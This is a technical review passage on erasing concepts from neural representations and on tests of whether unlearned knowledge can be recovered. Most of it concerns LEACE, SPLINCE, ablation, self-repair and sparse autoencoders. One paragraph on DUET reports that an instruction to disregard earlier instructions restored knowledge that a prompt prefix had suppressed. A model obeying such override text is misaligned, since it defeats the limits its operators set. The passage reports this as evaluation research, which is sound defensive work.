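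Training against an adversary reduced the contradiction classifier's reliance on negation words, but much of it remained, and the training made no significant difference on the other three tasks. Probe accuracy is a poor measure of whether a concept has been removed. If concept and task agree in 80% of examples, task features alone predict the concept 80% of the time, whether or not the concept's own features are gone. A common test of whether a model uses a concept is to remove the concept and look for a drop in task accuracy. The results undermine this test too, because accuracy dropped in classifiers that did not use the concept.

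One response is to estimate the concept and task directions together, as *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) does, assuming that distinct features determine the concept and the task. LEACE needs no probe, but it can't avoid the correlation either, since the average woman's representation differs from the average man's partly because their professions differ.

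### What the task label itself reveals

He and colleagues study the problem in chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube. A hospital might want to share representations of its X-rays so that others can train a pneumothorax detector, but without disclosing which patients have had a tube.

Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, and 20% of patients without one do. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess who has a tube by ranking patients with a pneumothorax first. A random patient with a tube ranks above a random patient without one in 80% of pairs, counting ties as half. This proportion, called the AUROC, is 0.5 for an uninformative ranking. In general, the best AUROC from the diagnosis alone is 0.5 + |β|/2, where β is the difference between the two proportions, here 0.6.

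He et al. call this inference "imputation." Conditional leakage is the information about the tube that the representation adds beyond imputation. It exists whenever the representation still depends on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He et al. measure it with a conditional AUROC, which compares only patients who share a diagnosis.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call the information in the label fundamental leakage, because disclosing the label also discloses whatever follows from it. They also prove that a useful representation must disclose something more if any input could have any label, as when labels are noisy. If the representation improves someone's chance of guessing the label by a certain factor, it improves the chance of guessing some other attribute by as large a factor, even for someone who already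 knows the label. That attribute may not matter to anyone, so the theorem does not rule out hiding one chosen concept such as the tube.

### Why equal averages force a gap

Linear guardedness requires every linear score to have the same average for patients with and without a tube, including the score that a linear readout uses to detect pneumothorax. Suppose that, in each tube group, this score is on average 1 higher for patients with a pneumothorax than for the rest. Let m₁ be the average score of patients with a tube and no pneumothorax, and m₀ the average for patients with neither. The group averages are

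with a tube: m₁ + 0.8 × 1

without a tube: m₀ + 0.2 × 1

They are equal only if m₀ − m₁ = 0.6. Among patients with the same diagnosis, those without a tube must therefore score 0.6 higher on average, so the score reveals tube status within each diagnosis.

A score whose average depended only on the diagnosis would have group averages 0.6 apart, but guardedness requires them to be equal. They can be equal if the score separates the diagnoses by different amounts in the two groups, for example by 0.25 with a tube and by 1 without, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1. Patients with a pneumothorax would then have different average scores depending on whether they have a tube. He and colleagues prove more generally that if β is not zero and the representation is linearly guarded, any linear score that separates the task labels on average must also differ by concept within at least one label.

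The gap also makes the detector worse. If m₁ is 0, patients with both a tube and a pneumothorax score 1 on average and patients with neither score 0.6, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4. If as many patients have a tube as don't, this happens in 64% of all pairs of one patient with a pneumothorax and one without. The difference grows to 1.6 when only the patient without a pneumothorax has a tube, but that is the case in just 4% of pairs.

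The conflict remains under full guardedness, because the same argument applies to the average of any function of the score, and hence to its whole distribution. If a representation is independent of the tube, any score computed from it that is also independent of the tube within each diagnosis must be useless for predicting the diagnosis. Even when the tube and the diagnosis are uncorrelated, global erasure can leave information about the tube within diagnoses. As in the earlier coin example, the representation and the diagnosis can together determine the tube even if neither alone carries any information about it.

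For linear erasers, the covariance between a representation h and the concept z has two parts:

Cov(h, z) = average covariance within diagnoses + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of patients with a pneumothorax, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares with a tube among patients with and without a pneumothorax, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average representations of those two groups. The last term comes entirely from the link between tube and diagnosis. LEACE makes the total covariance zero. If the average representation still differs by diagnosis, the covariance within diagnoses must be nonzero to cancel the last term.

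### Chest tubes in X-rays

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a tube, and 1,253 show both. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest, and predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886. RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, produced the representations. The attacker trained a linear model and a neural network on the erased representations of other patients whose tube status was known, and kept whichever did better in validation. The last column of the table is for TC-LEACE, an alternative that He and colleagues propose.

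| AUROC for | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnoses, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE version would have passed two common checks even though it still contained information about the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker reached an AUROC of 0.771, so nearly three quarters of the original advantage over chance remained. The first check, a linear probe for the tube, had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but the LEACE formula guarantees that result when the probe is trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, as it was here. In the second check, an attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804. This is below the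 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, which could wrongly suggest that the representation adds nothing.

The linear pneumothorax probe lost a lot of performance in exchange for this limited protection. About 73% of the loss came from pairs of patients who differed in tube status, and treated pneumothoraces became harder to detect than untreated ones, as expected from the arithmetic. The neural network lost only 0.021. LEACE had mostly hidden the link between tube and diagnosis from linear readouts, but nonlinear readouts could still use it.

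Sampling error in fitting LEACE explains some of the linear attacker's 0.606. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same representations that they released, a linear attacker still reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. With TC-LEACE, it reached 0.502 and 0.483. The theoretical conflict therefore seems real in these data, but it is small for linear attackers.

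This evidence covers one pair of labels from one hospital, and images showing a tube without a pneumothorax are rare. Each of the five test sets had 34 such images, and the attacker's validation sets had between one and nine. He and colleagues had explored these X-rays before they fixed their analysis plan. Two other networks gave similar results.

### Pairs of facial attributes

To see how much the strength of the correlation matters, He and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA with 85 pairs of attributes and four networks. In each pair, one attribute served as the task and the other as the concept. The most strongly correlated pair was smiling and high cheekbones, with a β of 0.68, but most pairs were weakly correlated.

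A linear probe again scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. On new faces, linear attackers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the network, while neural-network attackers averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. Within task labels, the figures were also between 0.86 and 0.90, and LEACE left at least 91% of the original conditional leakage.

Most of this leakage comes from LEACE being linear. The part that the theory attributes to correlation is smaller. With CLIP representations, a linear attacker who knew the task label averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the third of pairs with the strongest correlations. The damage to linear task probes also grew with correlation. A formula based on the arithmetic above predicted this damage closely from the unedited representations, so someone can estimate it before using LEACE.

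Correlation also makes nonlinear erasure harder. Avitan and colleagues used MANCE++ to try to erase each of 40 CelebA attributes while keeping the average loss of accuracy on five others within one point. MANCE++ stayed within that limit for 39 attributes when the other five were the least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. With a limit of three points, the counts were 40 and 34.

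### Preserving the covariance with the task

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters propose SPLINCE, an eraser that makes the representation linearly guarded while preserving its covariance with the task label. Among the linear edits that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE changes the representation least.

In the earlier example with two concept scores, c₁ for the background and c₂ for webbed feet, LEACE turns the two entries into 0 and c₂ − 0.6c₁. If the task is to detect webbed feet, this lowers the second entry's covariance with the task from 1 to 0.64. SPLINCE turns the entries into about 0.94(c₂ − 0.6c₁) and 1.56(c₂ − 0.6c₁), which restores the original covariances of 0.6 and 1. Both methods keep only the information in c₂ − 0.6c₁, but SPLINCE rescales it.

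Refitting the readout can produce the same stretching. Holstege and colleagues prove that when a linear readout is refitted without a penalty on large weights, every eraser that removes the same direction gives the same predictions. SPLINCE can therefore help only if the readout is left unchanged or refitted with such a penalty. In tests with the penalty, on biographies and toxic comments, it outperformed LEACE as the correlation between task and concept grew.

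SPLINCE could be most useful for language models, because refitting their last layer is usually impractical. Holstege and colleagues edited the final representations of three Llama models to remove gender stereotypes about professions, as in "plumber", while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". They measured how much a one-unit rise in a word's stereotype or factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". In Llama 2 7B, LEACE and SPLINCE both cut the stereotype effect from 3.59 to below 1. The factual effect was 15.71 before the edit, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, the factual effect fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLINCE. So preserving a covariance does not keep the model's behaviour constant, although SPLINCE retained more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models.

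SPLINCE preserves the original representation less closely, and Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers. They also have no theory of when it should beat LEACE. SPLINCE cannot satisfy both meanings of removal, because keeping the task signal while equalising the group averages forces conditional leakage. On the chest X-rays, its results for refitted linear models were within 0.009 of LEACE's.

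### Erasing within each task label

TC-LEACE aims for removal in the other sense. Among patients with a pneumothorax, it finds the direction that separates those with a tube from those without. It does the same among patients without a pneumothorax, then removes both directions. In the covariance formula, it sets the part within each diagnosis to zero and lets the last term remain. Fitting it requires both labels for every patient, but the finished edit is a single formula that needs no labels for new images.

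On the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042, with about the same conditional leakage as LEACE, but it loses linear guardedness over the whole population. An attacker who doesn't know the diagnosis can identify tubes better than after LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), because the representation reveals the diagnosis more clearly. TC-LEACE also does not stop nonlinear attackers, and He and colleagues offer no nonlinear version. TC-LEACE's guarantee is approximate for new patients, because one of its two directions was estimated from about 100 images with a tube.

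TC-LEACE is useful mainly when the concept and the task are strongly correlated. On the most strongly correlated third of the CelebA pairs, it removed about two thirds of the linear probe's loss on pairs of faces that differed in the concept. On the most weakly correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

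Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, also erase within labels, but during training. They fit a separate LEACE projection for each task label, refit all of them every five passes through the data, and use a predicted label to choose which one to apply to a new input. With smiling as the task and gender as the concept, their network reached 86.3% task accuracy, compared with 60.7% when they applied the projections only after training. The privacy benefit is less clear. A nonlinear attacker identified gender 54.8% of the time from their network and 56.9% from an ordinary one, both below the 58.0% possible from the task label alone. Switching off all the privacy terms in training, including LEACE, left the attacker's accuracy about the same.

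Erasure within labels leaves in any information about the concept that can be inferred from the label. This is reasonable when the label is an expert's diagnosis that the hospital has agreed to share. But if the label records past hiring decisions that favoured men, the edit preserves the association between gender and hiring, which someone may want to remove.

An edit can also increase conditional leakage. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, use a linear model to predict each entry of an X-ray's representation from the patient's age, sex and race, then subtract the prediction. In one set of representations, this lowered a linear probe's AUROC for sex from 0.979 to 0.507. When He and colleagues used the method to remove information about chest tubes, a neural network's AUROC for predicting the tubes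 within diagnoses rose from 0.877 to 0.944 on representations from RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 on those from another medical model.

This happens because the subtraction depends on each patient's own tube status. Suppose one entry is 1 for every patient with a pneumothorax and 0 for everyone else, so it contains no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. With the invented percentages, its average is 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for the others. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.2 for a patient with a pneumothorax and a tube, and 0.8 for one with a pneumothorax and no tube. The two groups now have equal averages, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can work out the tube status from this one number.

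## Experiments that delete a concept inside a running network

Probes cannot show whether a network uses a concept, so researchers delete the concept at one layer while the network runs and see whether the output changes. They call this an ablation. The output may get worse because the deletion damaged something else, or stay the same because the rest of the network compensated, so neither result is conclusive on its own.

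### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested in *Amnesic Probing* whether BERT uses grammar when it predicts words. They erased a grammatical property from BERT's final representations with the linear eraser INLP, then had BERT predict words from the edited representations. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

They added two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage deleting any directions would do. The other attaches the property's true label to each erased representation and retrains the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

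| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before (baseline) | Word accuracy after erasure | After random deletion | With true labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

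Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by fewer than 5, so the word-prediction step probably relies on part of speech. It doesn't seem to rely on where phrases start, because erasing that property did no harm, even though a probe could read it well above the baseline. Earlier layers may still use that property. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of erasure.

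Elazar and colleagues also ran the test with the word hidden, so BERT had to infer it from context. Erasing part-of-speech information then reduced BERT's accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". English has few conjunctions but thousands of nouns, so knowing the part of speech helps much more when the hidden word is a conjunction.

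### Repeats that delete fewer directions

INLP deletes so many directions that these results are hard to interpret. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with visible words. INLP now used 779 directions for grammatical role and 765 for the 45 parts of speech, and deleting the same number of random directions did more harm than deleting the property. The paper concludes that INLP cannot establish a causal link in these two cases. However, the result of the random control was almost inevitable, because BERT's representation has only 768 entries. Deleting 779 random directions leaves nothing, whereas the directions that INLP finds can overlap and so leave some of it intact.

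LEACE needed no more than 45 directions, and its random controls did almost no harm:

| Property | Word accuracy after INLP | Random control for INLP | Word accuracy after LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |

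BERT therefore uses all three properties, but how much it appears to use them depends on the erasure method. For the 12 parts of speech, the loss was 21 points with INLP and 4 with LEACE, although both methods reduced a linear probe's performance to about the baseline or below.

The choice of eraser can also change which layer seems to matter most for a concept. *LEACE* reports a test that erased 18 parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had little effect before layer 8, and did the most harm at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had earlier used INLP and also found layer 11 most important when the word was visible, but they subtracted the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. The peak at layer 6 in the later test therefore probably reflects general damage from removing so many dimensions.

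Researchers still use this kind of test to estimate what influences a prediction. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain language models, applies LEACE to models that detect diseases from text. After erasing a concept, such as a symptom, it treats the change in the prediction as that concept's effect.

### Concept scrubbing

After a concept is erased at one layer, the next layer may compute it again. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from the input to every layer. Each erasure changes the inputs to later layers, so erasers fitted to the unedited network may miss part of the concept. Scrubbing instead fits an eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, runs the layer, and fits the next eraser to the result, continuing this way through the network.

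The experiment removed part-of-speech information from language models and measured how many bits per byte their predictions would need to encode new text. Fewer bits mean better predictions. SAL is an earlier eraser that can also guarantee linear guardedness but doesn't adjust for correlations between entries.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
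| No deletion | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Random deletion at every layer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Scrubbing with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
| Scrubbing with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.17 |
| Word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random deletion had almost no effect on the larger models, so these models depend on the directions that carry part of speech. But the increase in prediction error is a poor measure of how much they depend on that information. After scrubbing, Pythia 6.9B predicted text worse than a table of word frequencies that ignores context, and losing one kind of information shouldn't do that much damage. Some of the added error must come from giving later layers inputs unlike those in training. The difference between the LEACE and SAL results also suggests this, since both methods hide the same concept from linear probes.

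These tests delete a very broad concept that plays some part in nearly every word. *LEACE* itself calls for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks that the model's behaviour changes as expected.

### Later layers can recompute the concept

To measure how well a network recovers from a single erasure, Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech at one BERT layer, let the network continue, and trained new probes on the later layers. When they erased at any of the first seven layers and the word was visible, the probes lost only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points compared with the unedited network. When they erased at a later layer, the probes lost 16.6 to 46.4 points.

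Two mechanisms could explain the recovery. After INLP, the representation may still encode the word's identity nonlinearly, and later layers can compute from "between" that it is a preposition. Attention also brings in information from neighbouring words. Erasing near the output leaves fewer layers for recovery.

Recovery was much worse when the word was hidden. After an erasure at layer 2, the later probes reached only 32.7% to 42.1%, not far above the 31.8% baseline. Recomputation therefore depends on what other evidence remains in the network, so the results of testing an erasure on one kind of input may not hold for another.

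Scrubbing the concept from every layer makes it harder for later layers to recompute it but may not prevent them from doing so. The erasers are linear, so a layer could still extract the concept from a nonlinear pattern in its input and use it before the next eraser acts.

### Other components can compensate

Even if no later layer recomputes the concept, other parts of the network may offset its loss. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final readout turns that total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. Researchers can calculate how much a layer adds directly to a word's logit, then delete the layer and measure how far the logit falls. If a layer adds 1.0 and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.3, changes elsewhere in the network have offset 70% of the loss.

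McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found about that much compensation in the middle layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, they disabled layer 18 and the contribution of attention layer 20 grew, a response they called the Hydra effect. Some later layers that normally lower the leading word's score also lowered it less. The model compensated even though it was not trained with parts of the network randomly switched off, which was a popular explanation for such backups.

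Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer, in several families of models. On ordinary text, the rest of the network often compensated, though usually only in part. The amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from the way the network rescales its running total to a standard size before the readout. Deleting a head usually makes that total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

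*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the parts of a network that compensate for a deletion are already active before the damage, rather than switching on afterward as the term "self-repair" suggests. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the first one adds, so together they contribute 1. If the first neuron is deleted, the second has nothing to subtract and their contribution falls to 0. The logit has dropped by 1 instead of 2, which looks like 50% repair, although the second neuron has followed the same rule throughout.

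To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that did much of the work, and they changed those neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the value it takes on the partner statement (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons or directions contributed to the correct answer. A backup that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the signal had fallen far enough, and then jump. The contributions instead followed a straight line:

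E(λ) = a + γλ

The slope γ is negative for a part that opposes the core and positive for one that reinforces it. It differed reliably from zero in 68 of the 81 cases and was negative in 52 of those. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the contributions at two other strengths, depending on the model.

Observations of undamaged networks support this account. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones). When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match.

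If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the output after a deletion fairly reflects the deleted part's net contribution, which takes into account the other parts that were already counteracting it. The output still understates the part's direct effect. Compensation also does not always occur. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, found that one model recovered from the loss of some layers but typically not from the loss of early ones.

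Most of this evidence comes from deleting layers and heads, which may carry many concepts at once. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same happens when someone removes a single feature. The true-or-false experiment comes closest to removing a single feature, because it changed only the signal that distinguishes a statement from its partner.

### Redundant storage

The same experiment shows how much of a concept can survive the loss of the neurons that carry most of it. When Ahmad and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B's single core neuron the value from the partner statement, so that it favoured the wrong answer, the model's margin for the right answer fell from 7.78 to 3.67, about 47% of the original. In the other three models, which had two core neurons each, between 43% and 46% remained. Some of the margin remained because the opposing neurons opposed the right answer less strongly,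 so duplicate copies of the signal do not account for all of it. But disabling the most important neuron would still leave a model that usually told true from false.

An incomplete deletion can also look like evidence of redundancy. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, a project report, describes an image classifier for drawings that combined three independent concepts: layout, shape and stroke. INLP lowered the accuracy of probes for a concept, but the classifier still did well, which the report attributes to multiple pathways. But INLP had removed only one direction. Layout and shape each had three possible values, and separating three group averages can take two directions. When the researchers used a different linear eraser to remove several directions, the classifier's accuracy fell along with the probes'. After INLP, the classifier may therefore have been using what remained of the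 original representation rather than a second copy.

### Deleting features from a sparse autoencoder

Erasers need labelled examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to break representations into meaningful parts without labels. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, describe the usual design. An encoder turns a representation h into a long list of feature strengths, f₁ to fₙ, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. A decoder then rebuilds the representation by adding up a fixed direction for each feature:

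h = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ + e

Here b is a constant and e is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the features don't capture. Training keeps the error small while allowing only a few features to be active. People or another language model then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. To delete feature j, researchers set fⱼ to zero, which subtracts fⱼdⱼ from h if e is left unchanged.

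Marks and colleagues proposed a method called SHIFT, which uses such deletions to remove spurious cues. A person looks through the features that most affect a classifier's answers and zeroes those that seem irrelevant to its task. This resembles editing a concept bottleneck, except that nobody has to choose the list of concepts beforehand. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a score for spurious correlation removal. It measures whether zeroing a few features related to a concept removes the unwanted correlation while preserving the signal that the classifier is supposed to use (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*).

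Zeroing a feature can fail to remove its concept for several reasons. One is that most autoencoder designs do not allow negative feature strengths. A single feature therefore cannot represent "male" with a positive value and "female" with a negative one, so the autoencoder needs two features. Suppose their strengths are (1, 0) for texts about men and (0, 1) for texts about women. Zeroing the "female" feature changes the second pair to (0, 0), but the "male" feature still separates the two groups perfectly.

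Zhu and colleagues remove this restriction by keeping the features with the largest magnitude, positive or negative. In Qwen3-4B, their version scored higher on spurious correlation removal than two standard designs. When they steered the same model to behave more safely, its score on a test of harmful requests rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with their features, and to 80.6 with the difference between the averages of two labelled groups. Their results therefore don't establish that autoencoders find better directions than labelled data would.

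Another problem is feature absorption, in which other features take over part of a concept that should belong to one main feature. For example, a "nurse" feature might include some of the direction for "female", so the "female" feature stays inactive in texts about nurses. Zeroing "female" would then have no effect on the texts where the stereotype matters most.

If the editor leaves the reconstruction error e in the representation, any trace of gender in e passes to the next layer. Discarding e also removes whatever else the features failed to capture, so a drop in performance might have nothing to do with gender.

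The list of features also depends on the autoencoder, not just the model. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared their features with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens, or pieces of text. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features closely matched one in the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Scores for spurious correlation removal varied with the amount of data but did not consistently improve as it increased. Two people using different autoencoders could therefore zero features with the same name but delete different directions, and a good score for one edit would be weak evidence about the other.

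### Fixing a concept's location during training

All these methods search a finished network for a concept that training could have put anywhere. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead choose its location in advance. Their test network compresses a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. They labelled about 83 of 96,064 training examples as red and added a penalty that pulls labelled examples towards a chosen direction v:

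penalty = 1 − z · v

Here z is the compressed representation, scaled to length 1, so the penalty is zero when z points exactly along v. Another penalty keeps the representations of different colours from being too close together. Training determines the rest of the arrangement.

Because the researchers knew which direction represented red, they could subtract it while the network ran. The squared error in reconstructing red rose from 0.00 to 0.28, while lime, cyan and purple were unaffected. Replacing red with medium grey would have given an error of 0.25, since each of the three colour channels would have been off by 0.5. The network therefore retained little information that its input was red.

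Permanent deletion was harder because nothing had stopped the network from using the red dimension for other colours. When the researchers set the weights into and out of that dimension to zero, the error rose by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan. They then trained a version that first pushed every colour away from the dimension and only later pulled red back into it. Deleting the dimension from this version raised the error for red by 0.34 and did not change the error for the other colours they tested. Picking a random colour in place of red would give an average error of one third, so the network did about as badly on red as random guessing would.

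These figures come from the best of the 60 networks that Fraser and Wielopolski trained for each design, chosen partly for how selectively the edit worked. Colours are also an unusually easy case, because red has a precise definition and all information in the network must pass through a single narrow layer.

Language models have no such bottleneck. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later account of the method, lists transformers as the most pressing untested case. A transformer might carry the concept past the reserved dimension through connections that skip layers, or use attention to recover it from input words that mention it.

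## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge can be brought back

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, such as a person's private details or cyberattack methods, but keeps its other abilities. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, sorts the methods for language models into two families. Weight-based methods train the model further, for example to raise its error on the material it should forget, and can badly damage its general ability. Inference-time methods change the input, activations or output while the model runs, without changing the weights. They do less damage but may suppress the output without removing the knowledge.

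In *DUET* (2026), a prompt prefix made a language model stop answering questions about Harry Potter, and its score on those questions fell from 40.0 to 4.5. Adding an instruction to disregard earlier instructions raised the score to 37.6, so the prefix had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge. The researchers then trained a model to behave without the prefix as the first model had with it. This model scored 6.0, and 7.3 with the added instruction. Training the behaviour into the weights therefore protected it against one kind of prompt. A claim of unlearning has to hold against more than prompts, because anyone with the weights can also read or change the internal representations, or train the model again.

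### Remembering and learning anew

A restoration test tries to bring the knowledge back by one of these means. Since a model that never had the knowledge could also learn it this way, researchers check whether the edited model gains more of it, or gains it sooner, than a control model trained from the start without the material.

Training a control is rarely affordable for a large language model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that does not need one. They start from a strict definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training, as they would have been if the other year had been correct. With θ for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning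 and Y for the answer, this means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger split the forgotten facts into two sets that reveal nothing about each other, such as the dates of unrelated events. They retrain the unlearned model on one set and question it about the other. The date of one event does not help anyone work out the date of another, so correct answers beyond the level of guessing must come from information that was still in the weights.

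Deeb and Roger object to tests that count the retraining steps needed to recover knowledge but have no control, because nobody knows how few steps would indicate that the knowledge was never removed. Some unlearning methods also make a model slow to retrain without removing any knowledge from it.

### New readouts on edited classifiers

Image classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers can compare them with controls. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used seven unlearning methods to make classifiers forget aeroplanes, one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They then froze each network and trained a new linear readout on all ten classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

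| Model | Aeroplanes, own readout | Aeroplanes, new readout | Other classes, own readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Trained without aeroplanes | 0.0 | 45.1 | 98.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 49.4 | 84.3 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 54.2 | 27.6 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 | 97.4 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 70.2 | 96.9 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 | 97.9 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 | 98.4 |

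Four methods almost completely stopped the network from predicting the aeroplane class, yet a new readout still recognised at least 70% of the aeroplanes. Not all of this is retained knowledge, because a control network that had never trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes reached 45.1%. The features it needs to tell ships from birds and trucks also help to identify aeroplanes. Only the excess of 25 to 38 points over the control is evidence that the four methods suppressed the class rather than removed it. SCRUB had almost no excess, so by this test it removed the class. UNSIR also came fairly close to the control, but it ruined the classifier for the other classes.

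Yong and colleagues prove that even when a model's output shows no sign of the unlearned class, information about that class may remain in the representation. A linear readout multiplies the representation h by a table of weights W to get a total for each class. Since h has many more entries than there are classes, some directions v satisfy Wv = 0. Adding v to the representation of every aeroplane changes none of the totals, so a model could give the same answers as the control while a probe identified the aeroplanes from v.

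Their second test retrained the models on only five pictures of aeroplanes until they recognised 90% of new ones.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes through the pictures | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without aeroplanes | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

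SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than the controls and kept more of their other abilities, which agrees with the result of the new readout. The other two methods show that a single measure can be misleading. SCRUB recovered fastest of all, but its accuracy on every other class fell to zero, as would happen if the model had started to answer "aeroplane" to everything. Amnesiac never recovered within the time allowed, although a new readout had found 74.7% of its aeroplanes, so a model can resist one kind of retraining and still contain a great deal of readable information.

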